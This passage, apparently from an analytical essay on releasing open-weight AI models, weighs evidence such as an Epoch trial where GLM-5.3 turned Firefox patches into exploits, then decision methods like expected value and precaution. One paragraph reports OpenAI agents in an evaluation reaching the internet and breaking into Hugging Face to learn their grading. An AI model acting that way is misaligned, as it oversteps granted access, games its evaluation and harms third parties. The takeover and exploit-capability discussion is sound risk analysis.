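The most realistic of these tests concerned the "patch gap", the time between a developer publishing a fix and users receiving it. Anyone can read a published fix to an open-source program and work out which flaw it corrects. An attacker who does this quickly can target people who still run the old version.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI attempted this with GLM-5.3, imitating an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. For each of the six versions of the Firefox browser released between 17 September and 26 October, the model received only information that was public when that version came out. It had up to 48 hours to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor clicking on anything.

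GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours, and each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. On the most recent versions, the flaw that the repair revealed was not enough on its own, so the model combined it with a second, unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported the second flaw to Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, which fixed it on 27 October.

The $1,000 figure leaves out preparation. Epoch spent more than $100,000 on its Firefox work, including building a realistic test environment, or roughly $17,000 for each of six versions. That is cheap for a criminal group but expensive for a teenager. If somebody shares a working setup, though, the cost is closer to $1,000. Epoch spent about another $100,000 on similar attacks against Google's Chrome browser, which failed. Ament and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe,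 because better instructions or a stronger model might succeed.

The trial is good evidence that the model can carry out this attack, but it did not measure uplift. Lambert observed that an attacker would still have to attract victims to the web page and then profit from the stolen files. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

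### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Anthropic says Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. This is the largest documented benefit of either release, but users are protected only after someone fixes the flaws and they install the fixes. Anthropic's later work on open-source software had a backlog of unreviewed candidates, which suggests that defenders had too few people to check findings. The number of flaws for which users had installed fixes by late August, when Z.AI published its weights, would be a much better measure of what the head start achieved.

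It is also unclear how many of these discoveries required Mythos Preview. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) noted that researchers could already find many of the same flaws without such models, which were often costly and hard to obtain. This reduces the model's marginal benefit, though perhaps not by much, because even if defenders could have found those flaws earlier, the flaws were still there when Glasswing began.

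Z.AI's list contained 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, including the Linux kernel, and rated more than 1,000 of them high or critical. Z.AI found these flaws before publishing the weights, so they show what the model could do for defenders but not what open access added. Outsiders should also be careful with high scores on flaw-finding tests. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which uses known flaws. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) points out that when CyberGym's creators had AI agents look for new flaws, 759 crashes led to only nine confirmed flaws.

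Epoch's trial suggests that publishing a repair can also create danger, because anyone with a model like GLM-5.3 can use it for clues to the flaw. A programme such as Glasswing produces many repairs, so its benefit depends increasingly on how fast they reach users. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping repairs private until they are ready to ship, and releasing them sooner. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, which may still be too slow when an attacker needs less than two days.

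### An open model in an emergency

The clearest case of an open-weight model helping defenders is still Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to investigate an accidental attack after closed models refused to help. The attackers were hundreds of OpenAI agents that had gained access to the internet during an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face to find out how they were being graded (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*).

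This is better evidence than most claims of benefit in the debate, because Hugging Face had a real task and tried the obvious alternative, which failed. The case also shows that a safeguard can stop a defender when help is most urgent.

The incident does much less to justify releasing GLM-5.3, because Hugging Face managed with GLM-5.2, a weaker model that was already public. It does support having some capable open model available. A marginal benefit of GLM-5.3 would be an investigation or repair that it made possible and GLM-5.2 did not. Mozilla's repair after Epoch's trial may be one example, though Epoch did not test whether GLM-5.2 could have found the same flaw.

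### Lambert's two essays

On 6 October Lambert, a writer on open models, argued that the predicted disaster had not happened. GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold that made Mythos Preview alarming, and its weights had been public for more than a month, yet there was little public evidence that much had changed. Lambert also suggested that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview itself had become open-weight in April. There would have been more attacks, but the increase would have looked like an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden jump in danger.

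The observation was fair, but a month is a short time. Criminals have to learn to use a new model, choose targets and carry out attacks, and victims may take months to notice or admit a break-in. If serious attacks took an average of three months to prepare and become public, with a constant chance of surfacing each day, only about 28% of those begun on the day of release would be known a month later. The three-month average is only an illustration, but with any similar average, a lack of reported attacks in September would be little evidence of how many were under way.

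Another problem with Lambert's claim about April is that selected defenders had been using Mythos Preview for more than four months by the time Z.AI published GLM-5.3. If they repaired many of the flaws that attackers would otherwise have used, a calm autumn would be partly a result of the restricted release, and would not show that an open release in April would have been harmless. If they repaired few, the calm would support Lambert's view. This is another reason the number of repairs matters more than the number of discoveries.

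Then a series of serious software flaws became public, and some people began calling the month "Black October". The best known, PHP2Shell, affected PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. GitLab, a service where programmers store and share code, also had a critical flaw. At the end of the month, news broke of a huge theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

On 30 October, Lambert reconsidered the earlier essay and stood by most of it, but admitted to being nervous about it. Lambert now doubted that "fine" was the right word for what would be an expensive change in how the whole industry maintains software. The new essay gave more credit to people who had warned of a period of instability, but noted that the chaos had so far affected only those running large digital products. The Wall Street Journal had reported that emergency response teams were under strain,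 which Lambert took as a sign that the system was working.

That reading is plausible, but response teams would be busy whether defenders were finding and repairing many flaws or attackers were winning. The steep rise in published vulnerabilities shown in Lambert's essay is ambiguous in the same way. It may mean that software is becoming safer because people are finding old mistakes, or that attackers have more flaws to work with. Telling which would require data on how many flaws attackers used and how quickly users installed the repairs.

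### Attacks made and damage done

The PHP flaws came closest to the disaster people had feared. PHP's developers shipped emergency repairs on 21 October, after researchers using OpenAI and Google models reported two critical flaws (*PHP rushes out emergency patches*, The Next Web, October 2026). News of the flaws leaked early, and many people expected attackers using AI to exploit them before they were repaired. By 26 October, attacks had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had yet reported mass exploitation (*PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, SC Media UK, October 2026).

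There was still some damage. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026). Such precautions cost money and inconvenience readers even if no one attacks. They are one harm of discovering flaws faster than people can fix them, but a far smaller one than a successful attack on a large share of the world's websites would be.

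The Binance theft caused far more direct loss, about $6.3 billion. The FBI blamed North Korea, The Record reported in November. According to Binance's investigation, the attackers prepared for months, in steps that included sham job interviews and hijacking an AI tool. In *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (The Jerusalem Post, November 2026), the security executive Ori Segal said the tool belonged to Binance and the other steps needed no AI. Lambert also considered cryptocurrency a poor indicator of new dangers because the industry has such a long history of thefts.

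In the week that Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, but before the model's weights were public, researchers at the security company Dream reported that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that, as of June, many of the AI-written exploits found in real attacks had been of poor quality. By October, Epoch's trial had shown that a public model could write good ones, so the June observation is weak evidence about later attacks.

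### What open weights can account for

The researchers found the PHP flaws using closed models, so they would have found them even if Z.AI had never published GLM-5.3. The discovery therefore can't be counted as a harm or a benefit of open weights. If defenders eventually conclude that what happened in October made the web safer, that will be a benefit of access to closed models, whose use companies could monitor.

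Open weights could still have helped attackers, because once a leak or a repair revealed where the flaws were, anyone with GLM-5.3 could try to write an attack without a company watching. Epoch demonstrated this for Firefox. It is much harder to establish whether criminals did it for PHP, because investigators can seldom tell from an exploit which model was used to write it, and an attacker who runs a model privately leaves no record with its developer. A company that hosts a model can search its logs for misuse and publish what it finds, so for the same amount of misuse, reports of harm are likely to name closed models more often than open ones.

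Some benefits are equally hard to see, because a small company that uses GLM-5.3 to repair its own software has no reason to announce it. But evidence of benefits is easier to collect than evidence of harms, since defenders can choose to report their successes while criminals have good reasons to hide theirs. If Z.AI wants credit for the benefits of open weights, it could ask maintainers which flaws they repaired with the published weights and whether they tried a hosted model first.

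The strongest April warnings look exaggerated so far. GLM-5.3 gave the public roughly the exploit-building ability of Mythos Preview, and by early December nobody could trace any publicly known catastrophe to it. This is evidence against the view that publishing such a model would cause immediate chaos. It is weaker evidence against Wiblin's warning, which was about criminals getting the model in April, before defenders had used it. Lambert mentions an increase in reported hacks, so Chmura's forecast may well be right, but an increase could also come from closed models, better detection or ordinary growth in crime.

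Researchers could use the patch gap to test the effect of open weights more directly. They could measure the time between a published repair and the first real attack on the flaw, for repairs released before and after GLM-5.3's weights became public. They could also compare open-source programs with programs whose code is secret, because GLM-5.3 can read a repair to Firefox directly but would first have to reconstruct the code of a closed program. Anthropic has shown that Mythos can do this with Windows, but Epoch has not tested whether open-weight models can. If attacks sped up mainly on open-source programs after late August, that would be evidence of harm from the published weights. If they sped up equally on both, closed models or some other cause would better explain the change.

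## Can an expected-value calculation decide it?

In August 2026 Z.AI had to decide about GLM-5.3's weights without knowing what they would cost or save, and months later nobody else could say with confidence either. One way to decide under that kind of uncertainty is to calculate. The expected value of an option is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added together:

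EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Selgelid describes the rule that usually goes with this sum, which is to choose the option with the highest expected value.

### The flaw-finding agent in numbers

Suppose the team with the flaw-finding agent is deciding whether to publish the agent's code and weights. It thinks that, compared with keeping the agent private, publication has a 30% chance of preventing $200 million in losses from break-ins and a 1% chance of helping attackers cause $10 billion in losses.

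Benefit: 0.30 × $200 million = $60 million

Harm: 0.01 × $10 billion = $100 million

Publication loses $40 million in expectation, so the team should keep the agent private. But if the chance of the attack is 0.5%, the expected harm is only $50 million and the team should publish. The break-even probability is $60 million divided by $10 billion, or 0.6%. The team therefore has to know whether the probability of an attack that has never happened is above or below 0.6%.

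If attackers caused no such disaster after 100 comparable releases, that would still be weak evidence about whether the true rate is 1% or 0.5%. The chance of that record is 37% if the rate is 1% and 61% if it is 0.5%, which favours the lower rate by less than two to one. Odds of 20 to one would take almost 600 releases without a disaster.

Expert opinion varies too much to help. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 47 biosecurity and virology experts and 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts, to estimate the chance of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

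The forecasters then learned the result of a good experiment in which a nonprofit, Active Site, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Of those with only the internet, 6.6% completed all three core tasks, compared with 5.2% of those who also had language models, a difference that chance could easily explain. The median forecaster had expected 12% and 27%, respectively. Yet among the 65 who answered again, the median estimate of the risk of an outbreak fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%, and 30 of them did not change their answer.

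That small change was reasonable, since a novice's skill in the laboratory is only one step toward an outbreak. Anthropic has argued that we should test whether open models add risk rather than decide in advance. Testing can show fairly well what a model helps people do, but not whether the resulting chance of a catastrophe is 1% or 0.5%.

People can start from the same data and reach very different estimates of risk. Selgelid reports that Lipsitch and Inglesby used records of laboratory infections to put the chance of starting a pandemic at between 0.01% and 0.1% for each year a laboratory operates. Fouchier used the same data, allowed for the special precautions in his own laboratory, and concluded that such a pandemic would happen once every 33 billion years. The two estimates differ by a factor of millions, and more infection records would not have closed the gap, because most of it came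 from disagreement about how much protection the precautions gave.

### Shrinking a noisy estimate

The team's $60 million is a rough estimate, and a rough estimate should count for less than a precise one. Before studying its own agent, the team could ask what similar releases have usually achieved. Statisticians call this starting expectation a prior. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, proposed combining the prior with the new estimate, in proportions that depend on how reliable the estimate is:

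adjusted value = w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior average

w = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + noise variance)

The prior variance measures how much the true effects of similar releases differ, and the noise variance measures how far estimates tend to be from the true effect. Suppose the true effects of similar releases average zero and typically differ from that average by $20 million, while estimates are typically off by $60 million. Variances are the squares of these distances, so the noise variance is nine times the prior variance. That makes w equal to 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or one tenth, so the claimed $60 million shrinks to $6 million.

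The estimate of harm has to shrink too. If it is equally noisy and has the same prior, it falls from $100 million to $10 million. The harm of publication still exceeds the benefit, because shrinking both estimates by the same factor doesn't change which is larger.

The verdict can change when one side has better evidence. If the team tests its agent on a hundred software projects and cuts the noise variance to a quarter of the prior variance, w rises to 0.8 and a benefit estimated at $60 million counts as $48 million. The harm still counts as $10 million, so publication now looks good even though nobody has studied the harm. Good evidence deserves more weight, but a developer could exploit this by measuring the benefits carefully and not studying the harms.

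A prior average of zero is also too optimistic for some harms. Criminals have used earlier hacking tools, so the team should expect some misuse before it looks at any details. And the formula assumes that effects follow a bell curve, whereas a few very large pandemics cause most pandemic deaths. The blogger titotal points out in *The best cause will disappoint you* that extreme estimates deserve less suspicion when true effects are sometimes extreme, and more when errors in the estimates are sometimes extreme.

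Nobody knows either variance for AI releases, and readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* pointed out that the formula doesn't determine which prior to use. The charity evaluator GiveWell makes a cruder correction. It multiplies the measured benefit of treating children for intestinal worms by 0.13, because nearly all the evidence for higher incomes comes from one experiment. A developer could similarly discount each claim and publish the discount with the reason for it.

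### The option that looks best

Choosing between estimates adds another error. Suppose the team estimates the value of all six release options, from internal use to open weights, and picks the highest. Even if each estimate is right on average, the team is likely to have overestimated the value of the option it picks. Smith and Winkler called this the optimizer's curse.

With three equally good options, the highest estimate is too high by about 0.85 standard deviations of the error on average. With thirty, the excess is about two standard deviations. For the team's six options it is about 1.3, so if the estimates are typically off by $50 million, the option with the highest estimate will look about $63 million better than it is. That is more than the benefit the team expected from publication. The real excess would probably be smaller, because the options share many errors.

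The option with the highest estimated value may still be the right choice, but *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, explains that people expect too much from it. This happens even with good data. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues at Meta, 2026) describes the same bias in randomised product experiments, where the effects of the changes a company selects for launch are often overestimated. Estimates of benefits that rest on an analogy are probably even more inflated.

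Picking the option with the highest estimate tends to lead to worse choices when some estimates are much noisier than others. In titotal's simulation of 30 charities, the estimates for half of them had errors four times as large as the rest, though those charities were no better or worse on average. The highest estimate belonged to one of the noisy charities 93% of the time, and picking it was usually a mistake. Ignoring the noisy charities and picking the highest estimate among the rest saved almost twice as many lives. In the same way, a vague promise about transforming science is more likely to get the highest estimate than a measured count of repaired flaws, because its value is much harder to estimate.

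Critics also select which claims to present. Someone who thinks of thirty ways a release could go wrong and publicises the worst has probably overestimated how bad it is, just as a developer who compares several agents and releases the one with the lowest estimated risk has probably underestimated that risk. It's worth asking both how many claims they considered before choosing one.

### A hundred thousand deaths a year

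Ryan Greenblatt's *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025) applies expected value to models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimates that publishing the weights of such models would kill about 100,000 more people a year in expectation than if only well-guarded closed models had this ability. He thinks publishing them would probably still do more good than harm.

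The estimate of deaths starts from COVID-19, which killed around 30 million people. Greenblatt thinks open-weight models of this kind would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. Valuing each life at $1–10 million gives expected damage of $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Greenblatt doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights could match that.

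The rest of the argument concerns a larger danger, that AI systems eventually take over from humans. Greenblatt puts the chance of this at roughly 30%, and expects takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20% of humanity. Open weights would reduce the danger by helping researchers outside the AI companies make AI safer, and by making the public more aware of what AI can do. If they did so even slightly, they would save more than 100,000 lives.

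The first figure, 100,000 deaths a year, needs more support. An extra 0.1% chance each year of 30 million deaths is 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would take an increase of about 0.33 percentage points, or a good chance of a pandemic deadlier than COVID-19. Greenblatt mentions that pandemics can be much deadlier and that one attack might inspire others, but quantifies neither.

Other estimates are lower, though they measure slightly different things. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated deaths from attacks by individuals or very small groups. If AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, with a 90% range of 1,200 to 305,000 for the second figure. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled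 Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert thought the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths would rise from 0.3% to 1.5% if models gained certain abilities. This evidence is compatible with Greenblatt's figure of 100,000, but also with 10,000.

We might never be able to settle the question by observing what happens. In a comment on the post, Vasco Grilo calculated that epidemics since 1900 have killed, on average, a share of the population each year that would equal about 2.4 million people today. Another 100,000 deaths a year would add roughly 4%. Most epidemic deaths come in rare disasters, so we could not detect a change of that size even with decades of records.

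The benefit is even harder to check. With 8.2 billion people alive, an expected 20% of humanity killed is about 1.6 billion deaths. To offset one year's 100,000 deaths, a release has to lower that expected share from 20% to 19.9988%. An equally small increase would instead bring the toll to 200,000, and Greenblatt accepts that open weights might help outsiders build more powerful AI faster.

The research benefit also depends on a long chain of events. Outside researchers have to use the model and learn something new from it. AI companies then have to adopt what the researchers learned, and any resulting method has to work on much more capable systems and prevent a takeover that would otherwise have happened.

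Some evidence supports the first step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) agrees that open weights make models easier to study for safety, and notes that the best open models trail closed ones by only several months, so findings could apply to fairly advanced systems. But a reader who replied to Greenblatt had found little sign that safety researchers used the largest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They mostly used much smaller ones, which the company could release separately. Greenblatt answered that researchers did use some fairly large models and would use larger ones in time, but also saw a substantial chance of further open models "basically not mattering".

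Greenblatt also concedes that the benefit would be much smaller if AI companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models. The post offers no evidence for the later steps, and Greenblatt acknowledges that it does not fully justify its conclusion. The public awareness benefit depends on fewer steps, but a public demonstration of a closed model might raise awareness just as well.

The result depends heavily on these missing steps. Suppose that all outside research on open models lowers the expected share of people killed from 20% to 19.8%, saving about 16 million lives. One more release would save about 165,000 lives if it supplied a hundredth of that research benefit, which is more than a year of Greenblatt's expected deaths, but only about 82,000 if it supplied a two-hundredth, which is fewer. The team with the flaw-finding agent could not tell 1% from 0.5% either, and in this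 case even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

Greenblatt does not treat the calculation as decisive. He calls such a release "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain and declines to campaign for it, but he also advises people worried about takeover not to campaign against it. He thinks a company would be acting aggressively if it published such a model without a decision by some impartial and legitimate body. This is a sensible response to an estimate that could easily have the wrong sign.

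### Tiny chances of enormous outcomes

The takeover argument is forceful because the stakes are so large, and either side can use the same method with much smaller probabilities. An opponent of the flaw-finding agent might claim a one-in-a-billion chance that it leads to human extinction. If the future could otherwise hold ten quadrillion people, that is 10 million expected deaths. A supporter can claim the same chance that the agent repairs a flaw that would have started a nuclear war. The two claims cancel exactly, but the result changes if either side assumes a larger future or a slightly higher chance of war.

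Philosophers call the general problem Pascal's mugging, because a stranger who promises a large enough reward could persuade someone who strictly maximises expected value to hand over any sum of money. Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell answered it with the same kind of adjustment that Smith and Winkler recommend. *My notes on why we can't take expected value estimates* summarises Karnofsky's view that a method is flawed if it uses rough estimates without preferring better-grounded ones.

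If uncertainty grows as fast as the estimate, a larger estimate counts for less. Suppose the true effects of similar releases typically vary by $10 million around zero. After accounting for that, an estimate of $100 million that could easily be wrong by $100 million shrinks to about $1 million, and an estimate of $10 billion that could be wrong by $10 billion shrinks to about $10,000.

This is reason to dismiss the nuclear war and the extinction, since the only argument for considering either is the size of the outcome. It isn't reason to dismiss pandemics, because COVID-19 showed that a virus can kill tens of millions, and a prior that treats such a toll as practically impossible is wrong. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe, or a cure for one, should have to give evidence for the mechanism, independent of how much is at stake.

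### Deciding with a range of probabilities

The team could also stop pretending to know a single probability. Suppose it can only say that the chance of the benefit is between 10% and 50% and the chance of the disaster between 0.1% and 2%. The expected value of publication then lies anywhere from a loss of $180 million to a gain of $90 million. Philosophers call such ranges imprecise probabilities, and there are several rules for acting on them:

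| Rule | Result for the agent | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin: choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad | Keep it private, since publication could lead to a $10 billion loss | Ignores how unlikely the worst outcome is and what people give up to avoid it |
| Maximax: choose the option whose best outcome is best | Publish, since only publication could prevent the $200 million in losses | Ignores the danger, which mostly falls on other people |
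| Highest expected value under the most pessimistic probabilities | Keep it private, since publication could be worth minus $180 million | Anyone can change the answer by widening the range |
| Catastrophe threshold: reject an option if its chance of catastrophe exceeds a limit, such as 1% | Unclear, since the range includes 1% | A hundred releases at 0.9% each have about a 60% chance of at least one catastrophe |
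| Unanimity: prefer an option only if it is better at every probability in the range | No answer | Leaves most hard cases to whatever people would do by default |

Maximin has a further problem with releases. Withholding an agent can also end badly, so the result depends on which disasters people remember to list. If the list includes attackers stealing $10 billion through a flaw that defenders without the agent missed, both options have the same worst outcome and maximin ranks them equally.

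Expected value and maximin can lead to opposite decisions, as in Selgelid's invented example of a bird flu experiment. Without the experiment, the expected toll from a pandemic is 10 million deaths. With it, the expected toll falls to 9.66 million because better control measures would limit a natural pandemic. That figure includes a 0.06% chance that the experiment leads to a laboratory strain that kills 2.5 billion people. The experiment is therefore justified under expected value but not under maximin. If the chance were 0.08%, it would not be justified under expected value either.

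Some people would refuse the experiment even if they trusted every number. Selgelid compares it to rolling a die once, losing $100,000 on a six and winning $20,001 on anything else. The gamble is worth 83 cents on average, but most people would be foolish to take it because they could lose their house. When a developer releases something dangerous, other people may suffer the losses from the developer's gamble. Selgelid suggests giving more weight to the worst outcome when the stakes are very high, and more to expected value when the stakes are low or people can make the same choice many times.

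### What the calculation can do

Expected-value calculations work well when harms and benefits are small and frequent. A developer can count the unexpected bills, leaked files and hours saved among a thousand users of an agent, and no single error will ruin anyone. Most decisions about email assistants involve harms and benefits like these.

It can also compare ways of releasing the same agent, even when nobody knows the probability of a disaster. Suppose a monitored service would keep 80% of the flaw-finding agent's benefit with a tenth of the risk of publication:

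| Chance of disaster if published | Expected value of publishing | Expected value of the monitored service |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | +$50 million | +$47 million |
| 1% | −$40 million | +$38 million |
| 2% | −$140 million | +$28 million |

The service is at worst $3 million behind and at best $168 million ahead, so the team can choose it without settling whether the chance is 1% or 0.5%. The 80% and one-tenth figures are invented. The team could measure the first with the trial of open and monitored access described earlier, but the reduction in risk is harder to measure and would depend on how well the team could spot misuse.

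Greenblatt's estimate is useful in the same way. Removing virology from the training data might cut the risk from an open-weight model to a half or a third of its original level. By the post's figures, that would save at least 50,000 lives a year in expectation. Even if the true toll were a tenth as large, filtering would save 5,000, so a developer can justify filtering without deciding whether open weights make a takeover less likely.

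Writing the calculation down also makes people state their assumptions, so critics can check them. They can't do this when a developer says only that the benefits outweigh the risks. Once the team knows that its decision depends on the 0.6% figure, it can ask how useful more information would be and how much evidence to require, given how bad it would be to release or withhold the capability wrongly.

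## Who should bear the burden of proof?

The team with the flaw-finding agent will never be certain that publication is safe, so it has to decide how much doubt it can accept. That depends partly on the evidence and partly on how bad it would be to publish wrongly or withhold wrongly. Philosophers use the term "inductive risk" for the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a claim.

### The cost of being wrong

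In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't leave it to other people to weigh the consequences of error. No evidence proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it should be depends on what happens if the hypothesis is false. He wrote that we should want far more confidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

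One objection is that a scientist can report a probability and let others decide what to do. Rudner replied that reporting a probability also takes a judgement, because the scientist has to accept the hypothesis that the probability is correct. This reply is only partly convincing, because an evaluator can report a range, such as 3–12%, and leave the developer to decide whether it is low enough.

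But the range depends on many smaller decisions that the developer may never see. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, gave the example of a study of dioxins, which are industrial pollutants. Toxicologists at Dow Chemical dosed rats for two years and published their count of liver tumours in 1978. Other pathologists re-examined the slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and seven more did so in 1990 at the paper industry's request. The three counts differed. The seven pathologists could not readily agree on some slides, so they settled those by majority vote. The 1990 count led Maine to relax its dioxin rules.

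A pathologist in a dioxin study who treats every doubtful growth as harmless will miss some cancers, and regulators may then allow too much dioxin. If the pathologist treats them all as cancer, industry may pay to comply with unnecessary rules. Douglas concluded that scientists have to consider these consequences themselves, because the people who later write the rules see only the totals.

People who test AI agents make similar decisions. The security company Irregular, for example, counted a single success as a completed attack. Such choices can be reasonable, but a developer that publishes only the final score hides them.

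Douglas's example also shows why it matters who has the burden of proof. The Dow study had 50 female rats at each dose. If a dose gave cancer to one extra rat in a hundred, there would be about a 60% chance that it gave cancer to none of the 50 (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). Similarly, a trial of an agent with 50 users could easily miss a harm that affects one user in a hundred. A trial that found no harm would count in favour of release if critics had to prove harm, but it would be far too little evidence if the developer had to prove safety.

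### A threshold for release

The cost of each mistake can be turned into a rule. Let *p* be the probability that a release is harmful on balance, *W* the loss from wrongly withholding it and *R* the loss from wrongly releasing it. Releasing is a mistake with probability *p*, so its expected loss is *pR*. Withholding is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected loss is (1 − *p*)*W*. The developer should release only if

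pR < (1 − p)W

Adding pW to both sides gives p(R + W) < W, and therefore

p < W ÷ (W + R)

If wrongly releasing a capability is nine times as bad as wrongly withholding it, the developer has to be more than 90% confident that the release is not harmful, because *p*, the probability that it is harmful, has to be below 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 0.1.

For the flaw-finding agent, the formula gives the same 0.6% break-even probability the team found earlier. The rule is the expected-value calculation in another form, so it can't be more reliable than the loss estimates that go into it.

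Legal scholars apply the same algebra to verdicts. Under Kaplan's formula, as given in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a jury should convict only if the probability of guilt times the harm of acquitting a guilty person exceeds the probability of innocence times the harm of convicting an innocent one. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the jury has to be about 91% sure of guilt. On this account, prosecutors have to prove so much because a wrongful conviction is worse than a wrongful acquittal, and this holds even if most defendants are guilty.

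The threshold varies enormously with the losses, all of which are invented here:

| Decision | Loss from wrongly withholding | Loss from wrongly releasing | Release if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email assistant with few permissions | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Agent that can spend its user's money | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Open-weight model that might help someone make a pathogen | 1 | 9,999 | 0.01% |
| Repair tool for a flaw that criminals are already using | 9 | 1 | 90% |

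The developer should release the repair tool even if harm seems more likely than not, because so much would be lost by delaying. So a rule based on how serious each error would be does not always lead to caution.

### Weak and strong precaution

Many people would start from caution. The precautionary principle is the idea that society should act against a possible harm before anyone has proved it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* traces part of the principle's appeal to cases such as asbestos, where scientists established the link to lung disease too late to prevent severe damage.

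The precautionary principle has a weak and a strong form. Under the weak form in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The strong form in the 1998 Wingspread Declaration calls for precaution whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

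In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) accepted the weak form of the precautionary principle but argued that the strong form forbids every option, including doing nothing. Strict drug testing protects some patients from bad drugs but keeps good drugs from other patients. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. Even spending on safety can be risky, because it makes people poorer, and poorer people tend to be less healthy. A stricter US limit on arsenic in drinking water would have cost more than $200 million a year and might have saved anywhere from six to over 100 lives a year. By one disputed estimate, every $7 million spent on regulation leads to one death, so the stricter limit could also have caused almost 30 deaths a year.

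The strong principle would likewise forbid both publishing the flaw-finding agent and keeping it private. Somebody might use the published agent to attack a hospital, but keeping it private might leave the hospital with a flaw that the agent would have found.

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel tries to defend the principle against this objection. He starts from the requirement that uncertainty should not be a reason for inaction when there is a serious environmental threat. Anyone who applies the principle then has to specify how bad the harm must be, how much evidence there must be for it, and which precaution follows. The precaution must also be proportionate, which for Steel means consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle used to justify it doesn't also count against it, and efficient if it is the least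 costly of the consistent precautions.

Suppose the team adopts the rule "if there is some scientific evidence that an option would expose hospitals to serious attacks, avoid that option". There is some evidence that publication would do this, so the rule excludes it. If there is similar evidence that keeping the agent entirely private would leave hospitals open to attack, the rule also excludes complete secrecy, which therefore fails the consistency test. The team might instead scan hospital software itself, or lend the agent to vetted security staff. If neither option exposes hospitals to serious attacks, the team should choose the cheaper one.

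This answers the charge of paralysis well, at least when a middle option exists. It also means conceding something important to Sunstein, because the consistency test only works if people hold the harms of a precaution to the same standard of evidence as the harms it prevents. Steel's version of precaution is therefore partly symmetrical, though losing a convenience, unlike a serious harm, would not trigger the principle.

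In a review of Steel's book *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Neil Manson objected that Steel would count the same harm two or three times. Steel wants precaution to influence how scientists interpret their data, which rules governments adopt, and how regulators apply those rules. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 6% chance that an agent is harmful but reports 12% to be on the safe side. A developer who withholds agents with more than a 10% chance of being harmful would keep this one private, although the 10% threshold already allows for the harm being nine times as bad as the missed benefit. Evaluators can avoid this double counting by reporting their best estimate, with its range, and leaving caution to the threshold.

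Manson also complained that Steel leaves "catastrophe" and "irreversible" vague and seems to use "irreversible" for damage that merely takes a long time to repair. The word needs even more care for AI releases, because a developer can never recall an open-weight model, even though people can repair much of the damage it does.

Under the threshold formula, a large enough benefit always outweighs a harm, which is not true under some forms of precaution. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* describes the principle as telling people, in some circumstances, to focus on avoiding catastrophe even when the risky option might bring substantial benefits. This makes some sense if nobody can estimate the probabilities. But a developer who applied it to every imaginable catastrophe would release almost nothing.

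### Presuming that innovation is permissible

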